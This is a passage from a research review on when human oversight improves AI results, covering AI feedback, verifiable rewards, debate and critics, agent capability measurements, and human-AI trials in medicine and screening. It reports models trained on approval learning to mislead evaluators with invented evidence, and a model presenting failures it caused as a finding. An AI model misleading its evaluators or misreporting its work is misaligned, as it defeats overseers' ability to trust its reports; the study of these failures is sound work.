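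Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, came close to testing whether complex tasks need human feedback. They trained models for three tasks (summarising, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue), once with human comparisons and once with AI comparisons, and asked people to judge the outputs. People preferred summaries from the model trained on AI feedback to those from a baseline trained with neither kind of feedback 71% of the time. The figure for human feedback was 73%, and the difference was not statistically significant. In the harmlessness task, raters found 88% of answers harmless after AI feedback and 76% after human feedback. Training still improved on the baseline when the AI supplying the comparisons was the same model as the one being trained.

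For those tasks, human comparisons added little or nothing to what an AI could supply at a fraction of the price. But Lee and colleagues still used people to decide which model was better. An AI labeller has also learned from text that people wrote, so a model that trains on its judgments is still learning from people indirectly. Most adults can judge a summary of a short post, so we can't infer from this result what would happen on tasks where an AI's judgment is much worse than an expert's.

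*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, describes the remaining question as how closely the AI's choices match people's, and how any bias affects the model trained on them. If the benefits agency uses an AI to compare draft letters and the AI tends to choose longer ones, a model trained on its choices will learn to write long letters, and another 100,000 AI comparisons will only strengthen that tendency.

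### Rewards that a program can check

In some fields, developers can train a model without people rating its output. When the model writes a program, the reward is 1 if the program passes a set of tests and 0 otherwise. In mathematics, the reward can depend on whether the final answer is right or whether a proof checker accepts each step. This is usually called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards.

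With such rewards, no person has to judge each output, but someone still has to choose the tests. If the tests for a payment program never include a claimant with two employers, a program that gets such claims wrong can still earn the full reward. Proof checkers are stricter because they check every step, but a person may still need to confirm that the formal statement has the intended meaning.

Checking also remains laborious wherever results come out faster than anyone can verify them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others.

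The benefits agency could use a checkable reward to train a model that calculates payments, because the rules determine the right amount. It could not do this for the letters. It would also have trouble doing it for fraud, because the "right answers" in its files are earlier officers' decisions.

### Where people still add something

The 2026 review describes work on combining plentiful but biased AI labels with a small amount of good human data, with mathematical guarantees that the result reflects what people prefer. In the letters example, the AI might pick the longer letter in 70% of pairs, while officers do so in only 50% of a random sample of the same pairs. The agency can then estimate the size of the AI's bias and correct for it. A few hundred human judgments may be enough to make many thousands of AI judgments usable.

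In *Hybrid Preferences* (2025), Miranda, Wang and colleagues applied deferral to labelling by training a router to send each comparison to either a person or an AI. Reward models trained on the mixture did better than those trained on labels from people alone or from AI alone. The pairs that gained most from a human label were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. The hardest pairs probably gained less because human labellers also struggle with them.

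Experts can also write down what a good answer contains. For HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI published in 2025, 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 health conversations. A criterion might give points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, or deduct points for a wrong dose. An AI model marks each answer against the list. Lambert calls such lists rubrics and describes how developers now also use them as rewards, which extends reinforcement learning to fields where no program can verify the answer.

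A physician writes a rubric once, and the AI applies it as often as training requires. The physician now sets the standard instead of judging each answer. Other physicians can read the criteria and object to them, which is much harder with judgments recorded only as clicks. But a rubric covers only what its writers thought of, and a model that trains on it long enough may learn to score higher without giving better answers.

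### People also fail on complex tasks

A task that is too complicated for a machine may also be too complicated for the person who rates the machine's work, and training on that person's approval can then do harm. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested this on questions about long reading passages and on programming problems. The researchers trained language models in the usual way, with a reward that stands in for human approval, and gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct.

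After training, the models were better at convincing these evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 points on the programs. Nobody had set out to train the models to mislead. On the reading questions, they learned, for example, to invent supporting evidence and build consistent arguments for false answers. Their programs became harder to read, and some incorrect ones still passed the tests that the evaluators thought to run.

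Wen and colleagues showed that training a model on approval can lower the share of errors that a reviewer corrects (*c* in the review formula). The model makes no fewer mistakes after training, and the same reviewer, who was good enough before, may no longer correct enough of them.

An additional experiment suggests that the reward was the cause. Wen and colleagues trained the models again with a perfect reward, based on the correct answers to the questions and a full set of tests for the programs. Correctness went up this time, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the models had learned to give the right answer without learning to explain it well, and evaluators often marked themselves as unsure. These results suggest that it may be hard to get both accuracy and acceptance from the same training, and they are a reason to prefer checkable rewards to human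 approval where both are available.

It is less clear how far the result extends, because the evaluators had only a few minutes and might have done better with more time or better tools. Many real reviewers have even less time, though, so the experiment probably does not understate how well they perform.

One solution is to give the human judge an AI critic. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, a 2024 paper from OpenAI, McAleese and colleagues trained a model to point out mistakes in code. It caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and on naturally occurring errors raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and filtered out some of its false alarms.

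Another proposal is to have two AI systems argue. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions from the same collection of reading passages that Wen and colleagues used. Only the debaters had the text. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. Persuasiveness seems to do less harm when an equally persuasive opponent has a reason to point out errors.

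Later results are less encouraging. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (also 2024) used weaker AI models as judges over a wider range of tasks. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed when they all had the same information. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. An AI critic with that bias would mislead the person it is supposed to help. A critic from a different family of models may be safer, as in the experiment on AI reviewers described earlier.

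AI help can let people usefully judge more complex tasks, but somebody has to test each arrangement on cases with known answers.

### What models still cannot do unaided

The argument that humans are needed because tasks are complex depends on the limits of current models. Two sets of measurements from November 2026 show roughly where those limits are in research work. OpenAI tracks the results when its researchers give tasks to its AI agents, which are models that carry out a series of steps on a computer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents finished, without human intervention, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, The Rundown AI reports that success rose from 13% to 35%.

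Agents' success varied widely by kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks of checking on a training run but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model. OpenAI's researchers also complained about the agents' judgment. They credited people with the ideas they sampled behind the recent model GPT-6 Astra, but said that the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

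The condition for useful review, *f*/*c* < (1 − *a*)/*a*, where *a* is the agents' success rate, shows roughly how this growth affects a reviewer's usefulness. In March, *a* was 23% and the right-hand side was about 3.3, so almost any reviewer would have improved the results. By October the right-hand side was about 1.2, and a reviewer who spoiled good work as often as they repaired bad work would still have helped slightly. For the training-run checks, where *a* is 79%, it is about 0.27, so the same reviewer would make the results worse.

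These figures reflect changes in the tasks researchers delegated between March and October as well as progress in the models. If researchers learned what agents are good at and delegated more of that, the success rate would rise even with the same models. If they delegated harder work, the figures would understate the improvement.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave models its own staff's work and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. An October round tested six models on 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and the top two met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this does not mean automation is two-thirds complete, since the models may have met the easier criteria, and their work on every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision. In one pilot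 experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, which someone who read only the write-up could easily have believed.

In Hong's November results, which covered newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%. Again, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop after their first attempt and miss the key findings.

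The "none of the tasks" result is less final than it sounds, because Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task before publishing the October results. Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If testers drop each task once a model can do it, models will keep failing the tasks that remain, so a fair history of what models can't do has to include the dropped tasks.

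AI models still seem some way from being able to do original research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

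These studies each measure the machine alone, so they don't show what a person adds. Where the machine scores low, a person could help, but they would have to spot failures like the one in the pilot experiment above and be able to correct them.

Designers and regulators who require human involvement because of a machine's limits need to date the requirement, because those limits can change quickly. The success rate on OpenAI's shorter tasks doubled between March and October 2026, a shorter period than many organisations take to change a procedure. A reviewer justified by evidence from the spring could have been unnecessary by the autumn, or have needed to be much more skilled. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that repeating the measurements for each new model is also getting harder. A requirement based on the need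 for a person to set goals or gather missing facts can outlast any particular model, provided that the person actually does one of those things.

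## Controlled experiments: do people and machines decide better together?

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people working alone, the machine working alone, and people working with the machine.

### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues began with 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that met their criteria, which included reporting a score for each of the three arms. These papers contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. To put the comparisons on one scale, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If scores on a test typically lie ten percentage points from the average, a *g* of 0.5 means a gap of five points.

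| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, for decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

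The first two rows can both be true because they use different baselines. Suppose people alone get 70% of cases right and the spread is ten points. Based on the averages, the team would then get 76.4% right, and the better party, here the AI, would get 78.7% right alone. Working with the AI would close most of the gap between people and the AI, but the AI alone would still do better.

In one experiment, people with an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better on another. The interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy of 73% were the same for every task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right and people with the AI got 69%. In identifying birds, people alone got 81% right and people with the AI got 90%. For every 1,000 hotel reviews, participants changed 40 more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. For every 1,000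 bird pictures, they corrected 170 more answers than they made wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. That would explain the pattern, but it remains a hypothesis.

When task complexity is the reason for keeping people in the loop, whether they are better than the machine matters more than the overall average. In these experiments, the team usually beat the machine if people were better to begin with, but people tended to worsen the machine's results if it was better. So the benefits agency has good grounds for keeping its officers in the loop if they are better than its model at spotting fraud.

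In decision tasks, which supplied about 85% of the comparisons, participants chose from a fixed set of options. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text or a picture. Gains were significantly larger in creation tasks than in decision tasks, though with only 34 comparisons the average gain in creation tasks could still be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues think creation tasks did better because the person and the AI can divide the work. For example, an officer drafting a letter with an AI can decide what the claimant needs to know and leave the standard paragraphs to the machine. But in most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person chose between the two answers.

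Showing people how confident the AI is or why it gave its answer made no significant difference on average, although designers have put a lot of effort into both.

The averages are a poor guide to any particular system, because about 98% of the variation in the synergy results reflected real differences between the comparisons rather than chance. The method may also slightly understate synergy, because it compares each team with whichever of the human or the AI scored higher alone, and that score may be partly luck, especially when the two are close. Publication bias is a less likely explanation for the low synergy, since journals would presumably prefer to publish studies in which people and AI did well together.

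### Did the participants have a chance to learn?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 studies to see what participants could have learned during them. In the typical study, people attended a single session, had no practice and worked through about 30 cases without finding out which of their answers were right. Only ten studies included conditions with such feedback, though these supplied 98 of the 370 comparisons.

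Synergy tended to be higher when participants got feedback. The estimate was +0.12 with feedback (95% credible interval −0.28 to 0.34) and −0.17 without it (−0.37 to 0.00). A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, if the statistical model is right. The estimated difference was 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69). Berger and colleagues put the probability that feedback goes with higher synergy at 84% and call this evidence tentative.

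The evidence was stronger for studies in which the AI explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, synergy was clearly negative, at −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11). With both, it was +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48), but this estimate comes from only 24 comparisons. In studies without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Explanations may make an answer more persuasive whether or not it is right, and people may need to see some results before they can tell good explanations from bad ones.

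None of the 74 studies randomly assigned feedback within an experiment, so the ten that gave feedback may have had easier tasks or better-designed tools. However, the direction of the result held when Berger and colleagues controlled for each study feature that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, one at a time. In three studies with data on individual cases, people learned to follow a better-performing AI over time, but only when they had informative signals.

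This reply shows that people might do better than the average suggests if their jobs let them learn, but many jobs don't. A benefits officer may find out that an accusation was wrong if the claimant appeals, but will seldom hear that an approved claim was fraudulent. Berger and colleagues themselves note that late or noisy feedback hinders learning. The studies without feedback may be more realistic for reviewers in that position.

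Seeing results may not be enough either, if the AI's advice has influenced those results. In an experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), physicians gave an effective drug to patients, some of whom an AI had wrongly classified as highly sensitive. Most physicians gave the wrongly classified patients more doses and then judged the drug to be more effective in them. Their attitude to AI and their view of its reliability made no difference. Treating patients differently because of a label can easily produce results that seem to confirm it.

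### Could anyone have found the best answer?

Researchers often conclude from such experiments that people trust AI too much or too little. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that this conclusion is valid only if a perfectly rational participant could have worked out the best decision from the information provided.

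They illustrate the problem with an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights. An AI predicts delays, and participants know that it is right 80% of the time and how confident it is in each prediction, but not how often flights are delayed. Suppose the AI is right about 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are delayed, a warning is right 80% of the time. If only one in ten is delayed, then of 100 flights the AI correctly flags 8 and wrongly flags 18, so a warning is right only 31% of the time. Participants therefore can't tell whether ignoring a warning is a mistake.

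Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Thirty-nine had a task with right and wrong answers, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only seven gave participants enough information to find the best decision in every condition, and three more did so in some conditions. Many also measured something different from what they had told participants. Only seven of the 39 clearly used the same scoring rule to reward participants and to analyse their answers, and at least 14 paid everyone a flat rate.

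Vaccaro and colleagues pooled a different set of studies, though Berger and colleagues say the problem affects some of those too. Hullman and colleagues accept that a properly randomised experiment can still show whether access to an AI raised or lowered accuracy. If people with an AI scored 69% and the AI alone scored 73%, the people scored four percentage points lower, whatever they knew. The objection is to blaming them for that gap, because some of it may come from instructions that left out the base rate. An agency could fix that by telling its officers how often each kind of flag turns out to be right.

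The objection also affects what counts as a good score. Many of the studies treated 100% accuracy as the target, even when an ideal participant could not have reached it with the information available.

### Radiologists who counted the same X-ray twice

An experiment can separate bad information from bad reasoning only if it measures what people believed before they saw the AI's answer and compares what they did next with what they should have done. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) did this with 227 professional radiologists.

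The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They saw the images alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. They used a slider to give the probability of each condition and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. There is often no definitive test for these conditions, so Agarwal and colleagues compared the answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The radiologists received training on the AI, including 50 example cases with its output.

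The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on a standard measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An ideal combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own would have scored 0.88, so combining the two could have improved accuracy. With the AI's help, the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and its predictions shrank by about 18%, but the radiologists' answers did not get closer to the specialists' on average. In the pooled experiments, by contrast, people typically did better with the AI than without it.

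Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was unsure. It also helped radiologists who were uncertain, but reduced the accuracy of those who were confident that a patient did not have the condition.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this by two errors. To see how they work, it helps to use odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. Someone who reasons correctly multiplies the odds they started with by the strength of the new evidence. Evidence that is four times as likely to appear in sick patients as in healthy ones should turn even odds into 4 to 1, or 80%. The radiologists behaved roughly as if

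odds after = (odds before)^0.88 × (strength of AI evidence)^0.26

For an ideal reasoner, both exponents would be 1. The small exponent on the AI's evidence means the radiologists gave that evidence much too little weight. In the example, their estimate would move from 50% to only about 59%.

The first error could not have made the radiologists' answers worse, because moving too little in the right direction still brought them closer to the truth. Their answers could have become worse through the second error, the double counting that Amin and colleagues modelled. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they were reading.

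Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 50%, and the AI then gives 30%. The AI may well have based its prediction on the same shadow. If so, its lower figure suggests that the shadow is less worrying than the radiologist thought, and the radiologist should probably lower the estimate. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice will raise it instead, because a 30% probability means odds nearly four times as high as the usual 10% does. The data showed this pattern: when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates where correct reasoning would have lowered them. In such cases, giving the AI too little weight limits the error, so it would be risky to train radiologists simply to trust it more.

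The clinical history, by contrast, brought the radiologists' answers about 4% closer to the specialists', a small but statistically significant gain. The AI had been trained only on images and could not use this information. This is direct evidence for the stronger version of the complexity reason, that a person may have information about the case that the machine lacks. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, given how radiologists behave, most cases should go either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone, which is a form of deferral. If radiologists could learn to combine the AI's prediction with their own information correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist who sees the prediction.

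Some of the usual doubts about experiments carry less weight here. The participants were about as accurate as the hospital radiologists who had originally read the images, and paying some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. However, results varied widely among radiologists, and 48% of them improved on average with the AI. The AI model also dates from 2019. A better model would be harder for radiologists to beat, and it would not stop them from counting the same evidence in an image twice.

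### Does it help to judge first?

If seeing the machine's answer distorts people's judgment, an obvious remedy is to have them write down their own answer first. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with online participants who judged criminal cases from witness statements. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain each judged three cases with the help of a supposed AI, rating the defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. In the third case, the AI's assessment contradicted the statements.

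People who judged this case before seeing the wrong assessment did better at first, but most of their advantage disappeared once they saw it. Initially, 66% of them gave the right answer, compared with 37% of those who saw the assessment first. They then saw the assessment and had to confirm or change their answer. Many who had been right changed it, and only 43% of the group ended up with the right answer. In the other group, 34% were right at the same stage, and the difference was not statistically significant.

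Only 25 of the 150 participants endorsed the AI's wrong assessment and 58 gave the right answer, so the other 67 must have chosen "medium". They seem to have responded to the conflict between the evidence and the AI by choosing a rating in between. Such errors would not show up in a count of how often people accept wrong advice.

The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases with clearer evidence. People who judged first again gave better initial answers. For innocent defendants whom the AI misjudged, they put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 among those who had already seen the AI's assessment. After both groups had seen the AI's assessments, only 31% of those who judged first and 30% of the others got all three of the cases it had misjudged right. Agudo and colleagues suggest reversing the roles, so that a person decides, the AI gives a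 second opinion and a third party looks into any disagreement.

These participants were not professionals, and the AI was wrong in a third of the cases. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested the same remedy on people with medical training. Their 48 participants, whom they call physicians although 18 were final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half answered before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then revise their answer, while the other half saw the recommendation first. All were told that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing.

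The AI's accuracy then fell from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and zero on the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different heartbeat, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. With only two possible answers and an AI that was always wrong in the last block, they must have followed its recommendation 42% of the time. Participants who had to answer before seeing the recommendation did no better overall, and in the last block they got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw it first.

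In the group that answered first, participants' unaided accuracy did not fall significantly. They could still hear the difference between a normal and an abnormal heart, but they stopped acting on it. Their confidence in their own first answers dropped sooner than their trust in the AI did. At the end, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when asked directly about changes.

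Schlicker and colleagues propose two tests for successful oversight. The team should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. In the first block, participants made a good AI's results worse. In the other three, they improved on a bad AI but did worse than unaided people, so they failed the second test, which a reviewer needs to pass to serve as a safety net when the system fails.

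The order of the blocks was fixed, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the AI's decline from that of tiredness, though the steady unaided scores suggest that tiredness was not the main cause. A drop from 90% to nothing within 40 recordings is unusually fast, and a slower decline might be even harder to notice. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers, who can compare results over thousands of patients, are better placed to detect it than a doctor looking at one patient at a time.

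Clinicians can also err by ignoring good advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, lists ten that reported over-reliance or related biases, but also describes clinicians who dismissed alerts or lost trust in a system after it made a few mistakes.

### When the machine is far ahead

The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled date from 2023 or earlier, and machines have since moved well ahead of people on some tasks. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in which several AI models act like a panel of doctors, proposing diagnoses, debating them and choosing which tests to order. The system and a group of physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests step by step.

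*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%. There were 304 hard cases, and physicians without reference materials got 22% of them right, according to *Better than a doctor* (Park, 2026), a report for the Korean news site iNews24.

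The reported results compare the system with physicians but give no figure for the two working together. They are therefore good evidence of the machine's ability, but they don't directly show whether a doctor should review its diagnoses. The earlier experiments suggest caution about such review, because the gap of 47 points on the hard cases is much wider than the 18-point gap for fake hotel reviews, where people already made the AI's results worse. To improve on a system that is right 83% of the time, a reviewer has to change correct diagnoses to wrong ones at less than about a fifth of the rate at which they correct wrong ones.

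On the other hand, it is often easier to recognise a good diagnosis than to think of one. A doctor who would not have thought of a rare disease may be able to confirm it or rule it out once someone suggests it. The system was also wrong in about 52 of the 304 hard cases, which leaves many errors for a capable reviewer to catch.

The physicians in the study were generalists, and Park reports the technology site TechCrunch's criticism that hospitals normally give such cases to specialists or teams. A specialist might narrow the gap considerably. The doctors in the simulation also had no patient to look at, so they couldn't use what an experienced doctor learns from how someone walks into the room. The study therefore tests the complexity reason only for information that is already in the file. As EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points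 out, the study also did not establish any effect on patients' health.

### What a laboratory cannot show

The biggest gap in these experiments is the lack of repeated exposure. A reviewer in a benefits agency might see 30 claims in a morning, as many as the typical participant in these studies saw altogether. Over months, reviewers might learn where the machine is weak, as Berger and colleagues hope. They might also come to trust it more and lose some of their own skill, as Schlicker and colleagues fear. Or they might suffer from approval fatigue, a decline in attention as requests for approval pile up. Tests in which people approve an AI agent's commands are better suited to measuring that fatigue. An experiment that ends after one session can't show which of these effects is strongest.

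Short experiments are also bad at studying rare errors. If a machine is wrong in 1% of cases, about 74% of participants who each see 30 cases will see no mistakes. Researchers therefore make the machine wrong much more often. Agudo and colleagues' AI was wrong in a third of cases, and the heart-sound classifier was wrong in half overall. People who often see errors have more reason to stay alert than people who see one every few weeks, so these experiments may overstate how well reviewers would perform with a reliable machine.

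A comparison by Agudo and colleagues suggests that people can behave quite differently at work than in an experiment. Their participants rejected most of the wrong assessments, while officials in Catalonia who use RisCanvi, a system that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend, depart from its assessment only 3.2% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the second includes all the cases in which the system was right. But unlike the online participants, the officials also have a workload, superiors and a reason to worry about who will be blamed if a prisoner they rated as low risk commits another crime. Hullman and colleagues warn that people in an experiment don't have the same goals as in real life, and call any inference from one to the other "a leap of faith".

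Researchers have also tried only a narrow range of arrangements. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work in advance, giving some parts to people and others to the AI. The average synergy in those three was 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could well be negative. The poor results for review are therefore not evidence against deferral, which hardly anyone had tested in this way.

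Finally, most laboratory tasks give participants all the information they are allowed to use. This makes scoring possible, but it means a participant can't phone a claimant to ask for a missing fact. Researchers can supply the fact themselves, as Agarwal and colleagues did with the clinical history, and measure how much it helps, but they can't learn from this whether a busy officer would have made the call.

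## Field trials: people and machines in clinics and courts

Unlike a laboratory experiment, a field trial can follow thousands of real cases handled by professionals with their usual workload, so errors can be as rare as they are in normal practice. The largest such trials are in breast screening. In several European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray), although almost all the women are healthy. An AI that could safely do some of this reading would save radiologists a lot of work.

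### Sweden: one radiologist or two

In a Swedish trial called MASAI, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software rated the risk of each scan and marked suspicious areas. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read scans rated low or intermediate risk, and two read high-risk scans. This is close to deferral, since the software determined how many radiologists read each scan, except that it never decided a case alone.

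The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These cancers are the best available sign of what the readers missed, although some grow only after the scan. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported this outcome in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, along with sensitivity (the share of cancers that screening caught) and specificity (the share of healthy women it cleared). The detection rates below come from an earlier analysis, as cited in the systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

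| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that interval cancers would be at most 20% more common with AI. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that interval is just below the limit of 1.20, so they succeeded. The trial does not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

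The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant but is hard to interpret, because sensitivity goes up whenever screening finds more cancers, even if some of them would never have caused harm. By the rates in the table, radiologists in the AI group found about 75 more cancers at screening, but the group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would presumably have turned up at a later screening, and others might never have become dangerous. It is reassuring that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless. An expert panel also notes in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

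Radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading, almost all of it because of how the scans were sorted. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans went to a single reader. If the other 10% had two, every 100 scans took 90 + (2 × 10) = 110 readings, 45% fewer than the 200 in standard practice.

The extra cancers were probably found because of the marks on suspicious areas, or because radiologists paid more attention to scans that the AI had rated as high-risk. The sorting is a less likely explanation, because removing a reader from most scans should, if anything, lower detection. MASAI introduced all these changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

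MASAI is strong evidence for dividing the work this way. It can't show that the remaining radiologist is needed, because no group of women had their scans read by AI alone.

The ScreenTrustCAD study came closer to testing the AI alone. Radiologists and an AI read the same scans independently, so the researchers could work out what different combinations would have found. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist with the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9% more). The AI as the only reader found 2% fewer (7% fewer to 4% more), which the researchers counted as no worse. Scans that the AI flagged still went to a conference of radiologists, who had a say in which women to call back. The result therefore suggests that an AI could do the first reading alone, but not that a screening programme could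 do without radiologists.

### Germany: a warning after the radiologist has decided

In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied a different arrangement, in which two radiologists still read every scan. Their study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German sites. The software tagged the least suspicious 57% of scans as normal. It also flagged the most suspicious 1.5%, but did not show the radiologists this label at first. If a radiologist judged one of these flagged scans to be normal, the software showed an alert with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to confirm or change the decision.

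This resembles the remedy of having people judge a case before they see the machine's advice, which made little difference to final decisions in the experiments described earlier. But those participants saw the advice on every case, while the radiologists saw an alert only when they had judged a scan normal and the AI had rated it highly suspicious.

Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds after 1,077 of them. Doctors then found cancer in 204 of these women, about 12% of all the cancers detected in the group. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers. That may be slightly too strong, since the second radiologist might have flagged some of them. The researchers plan to follow the women for two to three years to find out how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also right.

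PRAIM also gives an idea of what radiologists add when the software tags a scan as normal. In the AI group, it tagged 154,891 scans this way. Radiologists still called back 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers, about one for every 7,700 scans. They called back 94 women without cancer for each woman with it. Reading such a scan took 39 seconds on average, so reading each one twice would take about 3,400 hours, or nearly 170 hours per cancer found.

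The tag may have made the radiologists less watchful. When neither radiologist used the AI software, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that it would have tagged as normal, nearly twice the rate among scans that were actually tagged. But they called back slightly fewer of these women, and more watchful radiologists would probably have called back more. The numbers of cancers are small, and the two sets of scans may have differed.

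Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal. Compared with reading without AI, detection would still have been 16.7% higher (17.6% in the main analysis), and 15% fewer women would have been called back. This is some of the best evidence that a person is unnecessary for part of a task. However, it is a calculation from existing readings. The software's mistakes could also become more common if the scans or the population changed, and this would take longer to notice if nobody read the scans tagged as normal.

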